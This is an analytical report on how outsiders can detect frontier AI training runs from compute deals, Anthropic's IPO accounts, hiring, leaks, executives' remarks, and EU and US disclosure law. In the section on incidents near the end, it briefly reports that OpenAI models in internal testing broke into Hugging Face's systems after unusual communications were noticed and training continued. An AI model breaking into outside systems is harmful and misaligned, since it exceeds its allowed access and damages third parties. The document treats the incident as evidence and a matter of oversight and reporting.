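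Large orders also arrive gradually. Anthropic gets some of its TPUs through deals in which a specially created company borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, while Broadcom guarantees part of the debt. The first of these deals raised about $35 billion. Epoch AI expects lenders to release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. Counting the whole order from the day it was announced would overstate Anthropic's compute for many months.

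Orders for power equipment come even earlier in this chain. A developer or its landlord may buy gas turbines or generators because the local grid can't supply a site in time, as at Colossus 2, where Cleanview counted 59 turbines. Such a purchase is decent evidence that somebody plans a large site and is in a hurry. But a generator can serve any tenant, and the buyer may not yet know which company will rent the building. So even a generator order worth billions of dollars is evidence about when a site might open, but almost nothing connects it to a particular model.

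### The $900 billion of commitments

Press reports gave totals for Anthropic's contracts that ranged from $417 billion to $900.9 billion, partly because the company kept signing new ones and partly because reporters counted different things. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft from September, gives at least $518 billion with six partners. The public prospectus in October left out the total, so outlets calculated their own. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts it at about $800 billion. MarketWatch got $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that this figure mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

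The amended filing added the company's own figure of $895.4 billion. "Substantially all" of it is for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that a later version raised the figure to $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030.

Only $70 billion of the $895.4 billion, or about 8%, was due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. That is the most useful figure for anyone interested in training runs over the next year. It is still a large increase from Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter, which was close to $40 billion a year by the calculation in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

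The prospectus also gives the value of leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not begun. This value rose from about $50 billion in December 2025 to $321 billion at the end of June 2026, mostly for compute and infrastructure. In accounting, a lease begins when the owner makes the equipment available to the tenant, so Anthropic could not yet have trained anything on the computers covered by those leases.

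Reuters found that about 80% of the $518 billion in contracts in the September draft was impossible to cancel or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it has to pay the difference, and its Amazon contract has similar terms. This is good evidence that Anthropic expects to need the compute, though it may need it to serve customers rather than to train models. Dario Amodei has said that overestimating the growth in demand by a single year could bankrupt the company.

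Converting these sums into gigawatts gives results that vary too much to be useful. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), relaying The Information, reports that over 11 months Anthropic signed up for 14.8 GW for about $517 billion, or $35 billion per gigawatt. But Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* describes a contract with the cloud company Lambda for 350 MW at $35 billion, or $100 billion per gigawatt. Contracts differ in how many years they last and in whether the price includes the building and electricity.

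Before the prospectus, outsiders had to look for Anthropic's contracts in its suppliers' accounts, and the biggest ones were the hardest to find. Cape Fear Advisors point out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the Google and Amazon deals appear only inside much larger totals, such as Google's backlog of cloud orders. Smaller suppliers tend to name Anthropic because the contract matters so much to them. Their filings can also include delivery dates. One 401 MW lease, for example, has capacity arriving across 2027 and 2028.

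### How Anthropic divides its compute bill

The prospectus comes closest to the question of use in its accounts for the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in those six months, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Of this, $2.38 billion was cost of revenue, the accounting term for what it costs to provide the product that customers pay for. Some of the remainder ran Claude for people who use it free, and Downing calculates that this came to at most $640 million. The rest follows by subtraction:

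| First half of 2026 | Billion dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | 8.95 | 100% |
| Serving paying customers | 2.38 | 27% |
| Free access | at most 0.64 | at most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | at least 5.93 | at least 66% |

So about two thirds of the money was spent on something other than serving the public. That fits earlier press reports in The Information, which Epoch AI used to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Research was therefore about 60% of the two combined.

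The $5.93 billion covers more than final training runs. It also includes all the experiments and preparation that come before them, and Anthropic's own use of Claude, which is technically inference. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, so internal use may be substantial. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling roughly every month, if Epoch AI is right to value it at the prices customers pay. If Anthropic's internal use is growing anywhere near that fast, the research figure could rise a lot without any extra training.

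The share that goes to final training runs is probably small. As the first section described, Denain and Wu found shares of 9.6% to 22.6% at three other developers, with OpenAI's 2024 share the lowest. If Anthropic's share were in the same range, it would have spent $570 million to $1.3 billion of its $5.93 billion on final runs in half a year. This is only a rough guide, since the shares come from other companies and earlier years.

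Suppose that during those six months Anthropic had done the previous section's example run of 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on 100,000 GB200 chips for 100 days. The run would have used nearly six times the compute estimated for Claude Opus 4, but at $2.50 per chip per hour it would have cost $600 million, only a tenth of the research total. The published accounts would look the same if Anthropic had spent that money on experiments instead.

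Even if outsiders knew what a run cost, they couldn't estimate its size well without knowing whether it was pretraining or reinforcement learning (RL). To convert FLOP to dollars, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical speed and RL only 5% to 20%, because RL requires running the model so much. At the midpoints of these ranges, a dollar buys half as many FLOP in RL as in pretraining.

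Anthropic's compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to about $10 billion in the third, which was more than it spent in the whole first half, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Anthropic said customers wanted more than it could supply, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. The share spent on research may well have fallen in the quarter when total spending grew fastest, though an outsider who saw only the total might have guessed that a huge training run had begun.

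Still, a developer's researchers can also use capacity bought for customers. Downing quotes the prospectus as calling Anthropic's compute a "single, shared resource", and the company has software that distributes work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The same chip could serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night, and no contract would show the change.

### Who uses how many chips

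To compare developers, outsiders need an estimate of how much compute each one uses, whoever owns it. Epoch AI publishes such estimates for five companies. The most recent are for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
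| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure is one of the better ones because the company has disclosed its capacity in electrical power, which grew from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW during 2024 and had reached 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the power into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. It checked the result against a second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which came to 1.64 million, very close to the first.

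Anthropic's figure is less reliable. It starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI, not a neutral source on a rival, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. The memo also doesn't fit the spending figures very well. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, but according to the memo, it had about three quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because it uses many of Amazon's and Google's chips. The estimate has some support from Epoch AI, which estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle campus had 470,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025 and presumes that Anthropic was its main or only user.

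Anthropic and OpenAI account for cloud sales differently, which makes the two companies harder to compare. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic pays for the compute and counts all the revenue. OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used to sell GPT models to its cloud customers, at least before 2026. Epoch AI thinks the choice of accounting method could change either company's estimate by 10% to 25%. A developer may also be unable to move the compute used for these sales to research, because the cloud company controls it.

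OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If about half goes to research, as in 2025, that $25 billion would pay for about 40 runs like the $600 million one above, though OpenAI obviously isn't doing that many. In 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments, and outsiders can't tell from the planned total for 2026 whether that has changed.

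### Renting from a rival

A developer can avoid most of the usual wait by renting computers that already work, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Willison (2026) quotes the terms of the May 2026 agreement from SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity was growing. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The companies signed further agreements up to October, and together these could be worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Because either side can leave so easily, that total is much less certain than Anthropic's commitments to Google or Amazon.

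Outsiders can't calculate from the fee how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic uses, because the hourly price is not public. The $1.25 billion a month would rent about 860,000 H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each, roughly what Epoch AI assumed Anthropic was paying in 2024, or about 430,000 at $4. Colossus 1 accounts for roughly 280,000 of these, so the rest would be between an eighth and a half of Colossus 2 as it stood in June. SpaceX was also training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 in May, according to its prospectus, so the owner and at least one tenant may both be doing large amounts of work in the same buildings.

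Anthropic's first visible use of the SpaceX capacity was to serve customers. It doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for most paying users, removed a busy-time restriction, and raised limits for software developers using its Opus models. These changes are unusually direct evidence of what new capacity was for, but they don't rule out training, because moving customers to Colossus could have freed chips elsewhere for training.

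### Which contracts matter for training now

Most of the big announced contracts deliver too late to have supported models in training in December 2026. For the rest, the best clue is what each company has said the contracts are for.

| Contract | Capacity or value | When usable | Likely bearing on training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon (Project Rainier) | 470,000 H100-equivalents in Indiana at end of 2025 | Now | Strong: Anthropic calls Amazon its primary training partner | Epoch AI, Observer |
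| Anthropic–Google, October 2025 | Over 1 GW | During 2026 | Possible now | Observer |
| OpenAI–Oracle (Abilene) | Six of eight buildings by September 2026 | Now | Strong: OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra there | Previous section |
| Anthropic–SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month initially | Since May 2026 | Mainly serving so far | Willison, Tom's Guide |
| Anthropic's short-term purchases | $5 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Mainly serving | Hindustan Times |
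| Anthropic–Google and Broadcom, April 2026 | 3.5 GW | From 2027 | Later runs | ITPro |
| Anthropic–AMD, July 2026 | Up to 2 GW | First gigawatt in first half of 2027 | Later runs | James (2026), in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* |
| Anthropic–Lambda | 350 MW | After the Texas site opens | Mainly serving, later | Tom's Guide |
| OpenAI–AMD and OpenAI–Nvidia, 2025 | 6 GW and 10 GW | Mostly 2027 or later | Later runs | Observer |

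Most of the 16 GW in OpenAI's AMD and Nvidia deals must come after 2026, if it comes at all. This is an inference from the size of the deals. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and even if it tripled that again in 2026, it would have less than 6 GW in total. Adding OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle to these deals could count some computers twice, because Oracle fills data centres such as Abilene with Nvidia chips.

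A large training run would need only a small part of the computing capacity Anthropic ordered from Google in October 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt of TPUs is equivalent to about a million H100s. At 16-bit speeds and 40% utilisation, these could produce 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, about 23 times the estimate for Claude Opus 4. A run three times the size of Opus 4's would take about an eighth of the chips over the same period. Anthropic's later models may have used more compute than Opus 4, in which case a next-scale run would have to be larger, but Anthropic could probably still fit one within this order and use the rest for customers.

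## What do hiring, leaks and executives' remarks reveal?

Many people at an AI developer and its suppliers know what its chips are doing. Some of what they know gets out through recruiting, leaked memos and interviews with executives. This evidence is sometimes directly about how the chips are used, which evidence from buildings and accounts rarely is. It is also less reliable, because people repeat hearsay, leave out details and have reasons to exaggerate.

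### Job advertisements and new teams

A company advertises a job when it has the money to fill it, and has to describe the work well enough to attract the right people. Training runs require researchers who design pretraining, engineers who keep large clusters working, and people who find and lease data centres. The people who lease data centres work on capacity that may not open for years. Cluster engineers usually have to start some months before a site opens, so an advertisement for one in a new location indicates roughly when the company expects to use the site. Pretraining researchers work on the runs themselves, but advertisements for them are the least useful for judging timing, because a large developer keeps a permanent pretraining team, which does experiments between big runs and always has people to replace.

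Hiring is also slow. Suppose Anthropic had advertised for a pretraining researcher in early December 2026. After interviews, a notice period and time to learn the company's systems, the new researcher might not have contributed much before the summer, so the advertisement would have had almost nothing to do with the pretraining run that Anthropic planned to begin in January.

Changes in the skills a company asks for are more useful than a count of its job advertisements, because one advertisement may cover ten vacancies and the company may leave another open just to collect applications. If a developer that has always used Nvidia chips starts looking for engineers who can program Google's TPUs, it is probably planning to use TPUs. Outsiders may learn this before any contract becomes public, but they still wouldn't know whether the company wanted the TPUs for training or for serving customers.

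Hiring can be an early sign that a company plans to expand its computing capacity. In June 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic had recruited an experienced team, including two former Google executives, to lease data centres directly rather than only rent from cloud providers, according to 董 in *紧跟OpenAI！Anthropic拟签1吉瓦算力租约，中期目标剑指10吉瓦*. The team's leader, Tim Hughes, had joined earlier that year from Stack Infrastructure, one of the largest US data centre developers, where he was chief development officer. Anthropic's goal was at least 10 gigawatts of capacity within several years.

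By June Anthropic had signed more than ten letters of intent, covering over a gigawatt. The letters are not binding, and they give Anthropic time to examine the sites and developers before it commits to any project. Anthropic was also asking Google to guarantee the rent, because its own balance sheet and credit rating were too weak for projects of this size.

Anyone who noticed Hughes's new job that spring could have guessed that Anthropic wanted more control over its data centres. A company that leases a building this way usually buys and runs the servers inside it. But the hire was no help in guessing how large the next Claude model would be or when its training would start. A site that was still at the letter-of-intent stage in June is very unlikely to have trained anything by December. 董 notes that even if all the leases go ahead, they will provide far less capacity than Anthropic's cloud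 contracts for the foreseeable future.

Transfers of existing staff, such as Anthropic's in November 2026, can be better evidence about the next few months, because the company doesn't have to recruit anyone first. Outsiders usually learn of them only through a leak or a company announcement.

### Leaks compared with what happened

Some leaks come from people, such as employees who forward memos or suppliers who talk to journalists. Others come from computer systems, for example when a cloud company's catalogue entry for a new model becomes visible too early. Both kinds are more likely near a release, when the developer has to involve more people and systems.

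Enough time has passed to compare four claims from 2026 with what happened:

| Claim | When it circulated | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has finished pretraining "Spud" and expects a very strong model in a few weeks | 24 March | OpenAI released it as GPT-5.5 on 23 April | Right about the model and the timing |
| OpenAI will launch Spud on 14 April | Before 14 April | OpenAI launched it nine days later | Wrong |
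| Anthropic will release Fable 5.5 within days, at $10 and $50 per million tokens | 14–16 October | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, at $8 and $40 | Right that a new Fable was coming, wrong about the rest |
| Anthropic has finished training a stronger Mythos | June | Mythos 5.1 followed in September and Mythos 5.2 in November | Too vague to score |

The Spud claim came from an internal memo by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which The Information obtained. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* summarises it. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) confirmed that Spud was GPT-5.5.

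Altman's statement to his staff that pretraining was over is credible, because many of them would have known if it wasn't. His prediction that the new model could "really accelerate the economy" is much weaker evidence. OpenAI was reorganising its product teams and trying to catch up with Anthropic among business customers, and a chief executive in that position would praise the next model whatever it was like.

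Pretraining had probably also ended some time before the memo, because a month is very little time for RL, safety testing and a launch. Axios mentions that some Nvidia employees had tested GPT-5.5 for several weeks, so OpenAI probably had a usable version by early April at the latest. A report that a run has finished gives only the latest date it could have ended, and this one came too late to give outsiders advance notice of the run.

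It didn't include a compute figure either. In November OpenAI published a measure of how well its base models predict computer code. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Training methods had improved between the two, so similar scores don't imply similar compute. Whether Spud was a next-scale run is still unclear.

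The story got less accurate as other websites retold it. AI Agent Knowledge Base records the failed rumour about 14 April. It also dates the end of pretraining to 24 March, but that was the day The Information published its article. *What’s Inside GPT‑6’s ‘Spud’ Release*, from Lao Guo's Learning Space, described a model called GPT-6 that OpenAI had supposedly released on 14 April. According to the article, the model had 5 to 6 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and had taken 18 months, about 100,000 H100 chips and more than $20 billion. The name and the date were wrong, and the cost doesn't fit the number of chips. Renting 100,000 H100s for 18 months at $2 an hour each would cost about $2.6 billion.

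A code name by itself is a weak clue. In March, outsiders could not tell whether "Spud" would become GPT-5.5, GPT-6 or a model that OpenAI never released. Newer OpenAI code names such as "Doug" and "Bel" are just as uninformative.

The Fable claim began with a catalogue entry, not a remark by someone with an obvious reason to exaggerate. Sina's *突发！Fable 5.5现身Azure，硬刚谷歌新模型* (2026) reported that Microsoft's Azure cloud listed a model called "claude-fable-5-5" in one of its US regions and marked it as generally available. It predicted a release that week, partly because the previous model, Fable 5.1, had reached ordinary users a day after it appeared in Amazon's catalogue. That single earlier case was a poor guide, since The Indian Express reported that Anthropic released its next Fable more than three weeks later and called it Fable 5.2. Microsoft (2026) also used that name when it added the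 model to its platform.

The entry was less informative than it looked, because somebody may simply have copied the old model's entry and changed the name. It listed prices, a context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of 1 million tokens, and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to different AI providers, gives the same two limits for Fable 5.1. The entry's prices also matched Fable 5.1's, judging by Fable 5.2's prices of $8 and $40, which reflect a cut of about 20%.

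LiteLLM's software had also listed the new name, but one of the commenters Sina quotes pointed out that LiteLLM routinely copies Azure's catalogue, so its listing was not independent confirmation.

Nobody has publicly explained the number 5.5. Anthropic may have changed the name, Microsoft may have used a placeholder, or the entry may have been for a different model. In any case, a cloud company has little reason to list a model until training is nearly over, so outsiders can use a catalogue entry to anticipate a release but not a training run.

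Some users suspected that Anthropic was sending difficult requests for Claude Opus 5.5 to a stronger model. To check, they told the model not to search the web and asked it about VoxelBench, a test of spatial reasoning, and about an account that posts news of unreleased models. According to Sina, Opus 5.5's training data ends too early to cover either, so a correct answer suggested that it came from a newer model. But this test only detects more recent training data, which a model can have without having a larger base model. The idea that this model was "Fable 5.5" was a guess.

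Vague leaks are hard to judge. In June, a commentator claimed that a stronger Mythos had finished training. Both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 fit that description, and "finished training" could mean either a new base model or another round of RL on the old one. If a developer releases a new version every few months, almost any claim like this will eventually seem to come true. The commentator may have had good information, but nobody could check the claim without a date, a name or a scale of training.

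It helps to ask how a leak's source could know. Employees working on a model know whether its pretraining is finished, but they may not know the release date, which their managers can change the day before. It also helps to trace a story to its origin, since ten articles about Spud that all cite The Information count as one source. Four cases are too few to estimate how often leaks are right. They are also the cases people remembered, and a correct leak about a model that the company later abandoned might never be confirmed.

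### Closing a product to free compute

Around the time of the Spud memo, OpenAI announced that it was closing its video app, Sora. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wanted to free computing capacity for Spud and other priorities. Closing a product is a bigger sacrifice than making a remark, so the closure is good evidence that OpenAI was short of chips. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because Spud's pretraining was already over by then and Sora's chips could only have helped with RL, testing or serving the finished model to customers.

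OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained the closure to Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said the company's priorities were a personal assistant and AI that can solve hard problems, and it did not have enough compute for both. Sora's models were also built very differently from the GPT series, which made it hard to develop both. OpenAI kept image generation, which is popular and uses GPT technology, and continued Sora research for robotics. So the closure was partly a decision about which technology to develop, and the remaining Sora research still needed some chips.

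Brockman said compute was limited because demand for OpenAI's models was high. If so, much of the capacity freed by closing Sora may have gone to customers. The pretraining run in the news had already finished, although an outsider who knew only about the closure might have expected a huge run to start soon.

### What executives have to gain

Executives know more about training runs than almost anyone, but they have strong reasons to exaggerate. A company that is raising money benefits if investors expect a much better model soon. Researchers want to work on the most ambitious projects, so talking about a very large run helps with recruitment. If a rival has just released a good model, promising a better one may stop customers from switching.

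An executive's remark can be true and still reveal little. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models coming this year". He was right, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. But he gave no sizes or dates, and smaller improvements would probably have made the remark look true too. *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that he called GPT-5.5 "a beginning point" after its release. That suggests more models to come, though not necessarily a larger base model.

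Some remarks are more specific. On 11 March 2026, Altman said at an event that OpenAI was training a model at Abilene that he hoped would become the best in the world. Outsiders could learn from this that training had begun and where, but not whether he meant pretraining or RL. He may well have meant RL, since Spud's pretraining was finished or nearly finished by then. Elon Musk has been more specific still, publicly listing models that his company was training.

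A statement that hurts the speaker's commercial interests deserves more weight than one that helps them. Suppose, for example, that an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is training its largest model yet. The chief executive would hint at this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it weren't, because "largest" can mean many things. Hearing the hint should then raise the outsider's estimate only to 60%.

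Now suppose the outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the company has delayed a run. Suppose also that the chief executive would admit a real delay 40% of the time and claim a delay that hadn't happened only 2% of the time. An admission should then raise the estimate from 50% to about 95%. Admissions of delay are much stronger evidence than boasts, though executives make them less often.

It is hard to tell how much a statement harms the speaker's interests. Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed its pretraining run until January seems harmful to the company, because the delay probably means a later product. But he had been asking the whole industry to slow down, so the announcement also made Anthropic look consistent. It is still better evidence than most remarks, because it was specific and Anthropic can face legal trouble if it misleads investors.

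Amodei's more general calls for a slower pace are much weaker evidence about Anthropic's own plans, and they don't show that the company had already slowed down. In a prospectus passage quoted by thezvi, Anthropic warns that his call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

Securities law can also limit what a company says. thezvi notes that Anthropic was in a quiet period until 14 December 2026 because of its stock market listing, and that publishing new training figures might expose it to lawsuits for leaving them out of the prospectus. Amodei still announced the delay two weeks before the quiet period ended, but Anthropic's silence that autumn was poor evidence that it wasn't training a new model.

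In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a chart of the company's log-perplexity scores in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity measures how well a base model predicts the next token in data it did not see in training, and lower scores are better. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models score below 0.8. Pachocki acknowledged that the chart would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such figures as closely guarded trade secrets.

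The disclosure may have harmed OpenAI less than this suggests. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, argues that the numbers can't be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish them. Microsoft soon released a comparable figure for one of its own models. OpenAI also had something to gain, because Pachocki was proposing that the industry base common limits partly on a measure OpenAI already tracked, and because the chart shows rapid progress in 2026, which is good publicity.

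The flat part of the chart is therefore easier to believe than the steep part. OpenAI's base models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and the company had no obvious reason to invent such an unflattering result. The steep improvement in 2026 needs more checking. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, but the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the chart's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the improvement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small. The steep part is also the most relevant to the next generation, because it includes a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

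## What must developers disclose about models in training?

No law in the European Union or the United States requires developers to tell the public that they have started training a model. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires companies to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, about very large models, and the Commission expects them to do so before training begins. These notices are confidential, so a few Commission officials may already know about training that outsiders are trying to detect from indirect evidence such as cooling towers and company accounts.

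### The EU's two-week notice

The AI Act has extra rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means models powerful enough to cause harm across the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that much and Claude Opus 4 about 15 times. The European Commission says the threshold is under review, but even if it were ten times higher, a next-scale run at OpenAI or Anthropic would almost certainly exceed it.

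The European Commission's *Article 52* page says a company has to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition matters more because companies plan runs this large. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that companies set aside the computing power in advance, so they should estimate the total before pretraining starts and notify within two weeks if it is over the threshold. If a developer decides on 1 December to start a run on 15 January that will pass the threshold, its notice is due by 15 December, a month before training starts.

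A developer that disagreed and waited until the run had passed 10²⁵ FLOP would hardly delay the notice. The earlier example run, with 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, would pass that threshold after about 28 hours.

The notice should give the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures and explain how the company calculated it. Outside estimates are often wrong by a factor of two, so this would be a big improvement on anything public. But the figure is a forecast, and the guidelines don't list the start date among the things a notice should contain. A company could therefore notify the Commission in December and then postpone the run until spring, leaving the Commission with a notice about a run that hasn't started. A single total also doesn't separate pretraining from RL.

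The total can also include compute used outside the training run. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission tells companies to count the compute they spend generating artificial training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. A developer that relied more on such data could report a much higher total without a larger training run.

### Which runs the notice misses

The Commission treats everything that a developer builds from one large pretraining run as the same model, whatever name the developer sells it under. A new base model therefore needs a new notice. A huge RL run on an old base model apparently doesn't, because the old model is already over the threshold and the developer has already notified the Commission about it. In the earlier example of Alder 4, the company could multiply its RL compute by five and still have the same model under EU law. The notice is therefore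 good for detecting next-scale pretraining runs but nearly useless for detecting next-scale RL runs on existing base models.

The European Commission chose this rule because it could not find a good boundary between a minor update and a new model. It acknowledges that someone may need non-public technical details to tell whether a release counts as a new model.

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply with the rule until 2 August 2027, and the European Commission accepts that this grace period may cover some releases happening now. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If Claude Opus 4.8 shares Opus 4's pretraining, as guessed in the LessWrong post mentioned earlier, it may still be in the grace period.

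Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and its definition of a provider refers to a company that puts a model on the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, argues that together these definitions leave it unclear whether the Act's duties would apply to a developer with a dangerous model in internal testing.

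The Commission reads the law differently. In its view, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run, and the notice is due when a company "is training" such a model. Article 52 supports this fairly well, because a duty that begins when a company knows its model *will* pass the threshold would make little sense if it applied only to finished products. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

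A developer that plans to sell its model in Europe has little reason to test the argument, because the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The doubt matters more for a model that the developer never plans to release. The European Commission says that internal use counts as putting a model on the market at least when the model is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or when it affects the rights of people there. A model that only helped the company's researchers might not meet either condition. The Act also exempts models built and used solely for scientific research.

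### What the public gets to see

Companies send their notices through a platform called EU SEND. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe the platform as protecting the confidentiality of submissions. Only the Commission and the company would normally see the FLOP figure.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. This duty has applied since August 2025, but no official list seems to have appeared by early December 2026. If the Commission does publish one, it must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and a developer could reasonably argue that the existence of an unannounced model is both. If the Commission agreed, the list would include the model only after its release, so outsiders could not use it to find out what is in training.

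The Commission's first formal requests for information did not cover upcoming training runs either. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set on safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not officially named the recipients. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The later date is probably when a senior Commission official confirmed them, as 虎嗅网 reports.

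The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and require a company to fix problems. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that these powers are less useful than they look, because developers still partly decide for themselves what counts as "safe" or even as "frontier". For the narrower question of whether a big run has started, the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP avoids most of this problem, because a developer has much less room to dispute that a run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP exceeds it than to dispute what "frontier" means.

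The threshold is also the only automatic test in use. The Act lets the Commission add other tests based on what models can do, and designate smaller models individually. But in 2026 the Commission gave low priority to working out its criteria for designation, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Information about training sometimes comes out after something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models still in internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a report on 26 August. 虎嗅网 reports that safety experts found OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let the training continue. Outsiders therefore got detailed evidence about use, but they learned only in August that a run had been under way in May.

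The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The reports are also confidential, and not every incident will qualify. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the Hugging Face attack reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

### The United States

The US government once required developers to report training in progress. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to tell the federal government about current and planned training, how they protected the model's weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. They also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations per second.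 About 40,000 GB200 chips would reach that speed, so the first building at the Abilene site would have qualified on its own.

These reports went to the government, not the public. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The order probably covered few training runs while it was in force. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4.5 was trained with somewhat less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 3, which xAI released four weeks after the revocation, was trained with well over that amount.

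State laws require some disclosure, but mostly later in a model's life. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and RL towards the total. The law covers a company as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, but the company doesn't have to announce the training run. It must publish a report on each new model by the time it deploys it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a general safety framework.

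SB 53 comes closest to covering training in its rules on internal use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. Even officials who read them may learn only that a company is using a model internally, and by then the model's pretraining is probably over.

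New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the California law closely. Developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but starting a training run does not count as an incident. Illinois' SB 315 goes further on paper, because developing a model, not just deploying one, brings a company under the law. But 虎嗅网 finds that the main disclosures in the state laws still come at deployment. Before then, risk assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits provide only indirect scrutiny.

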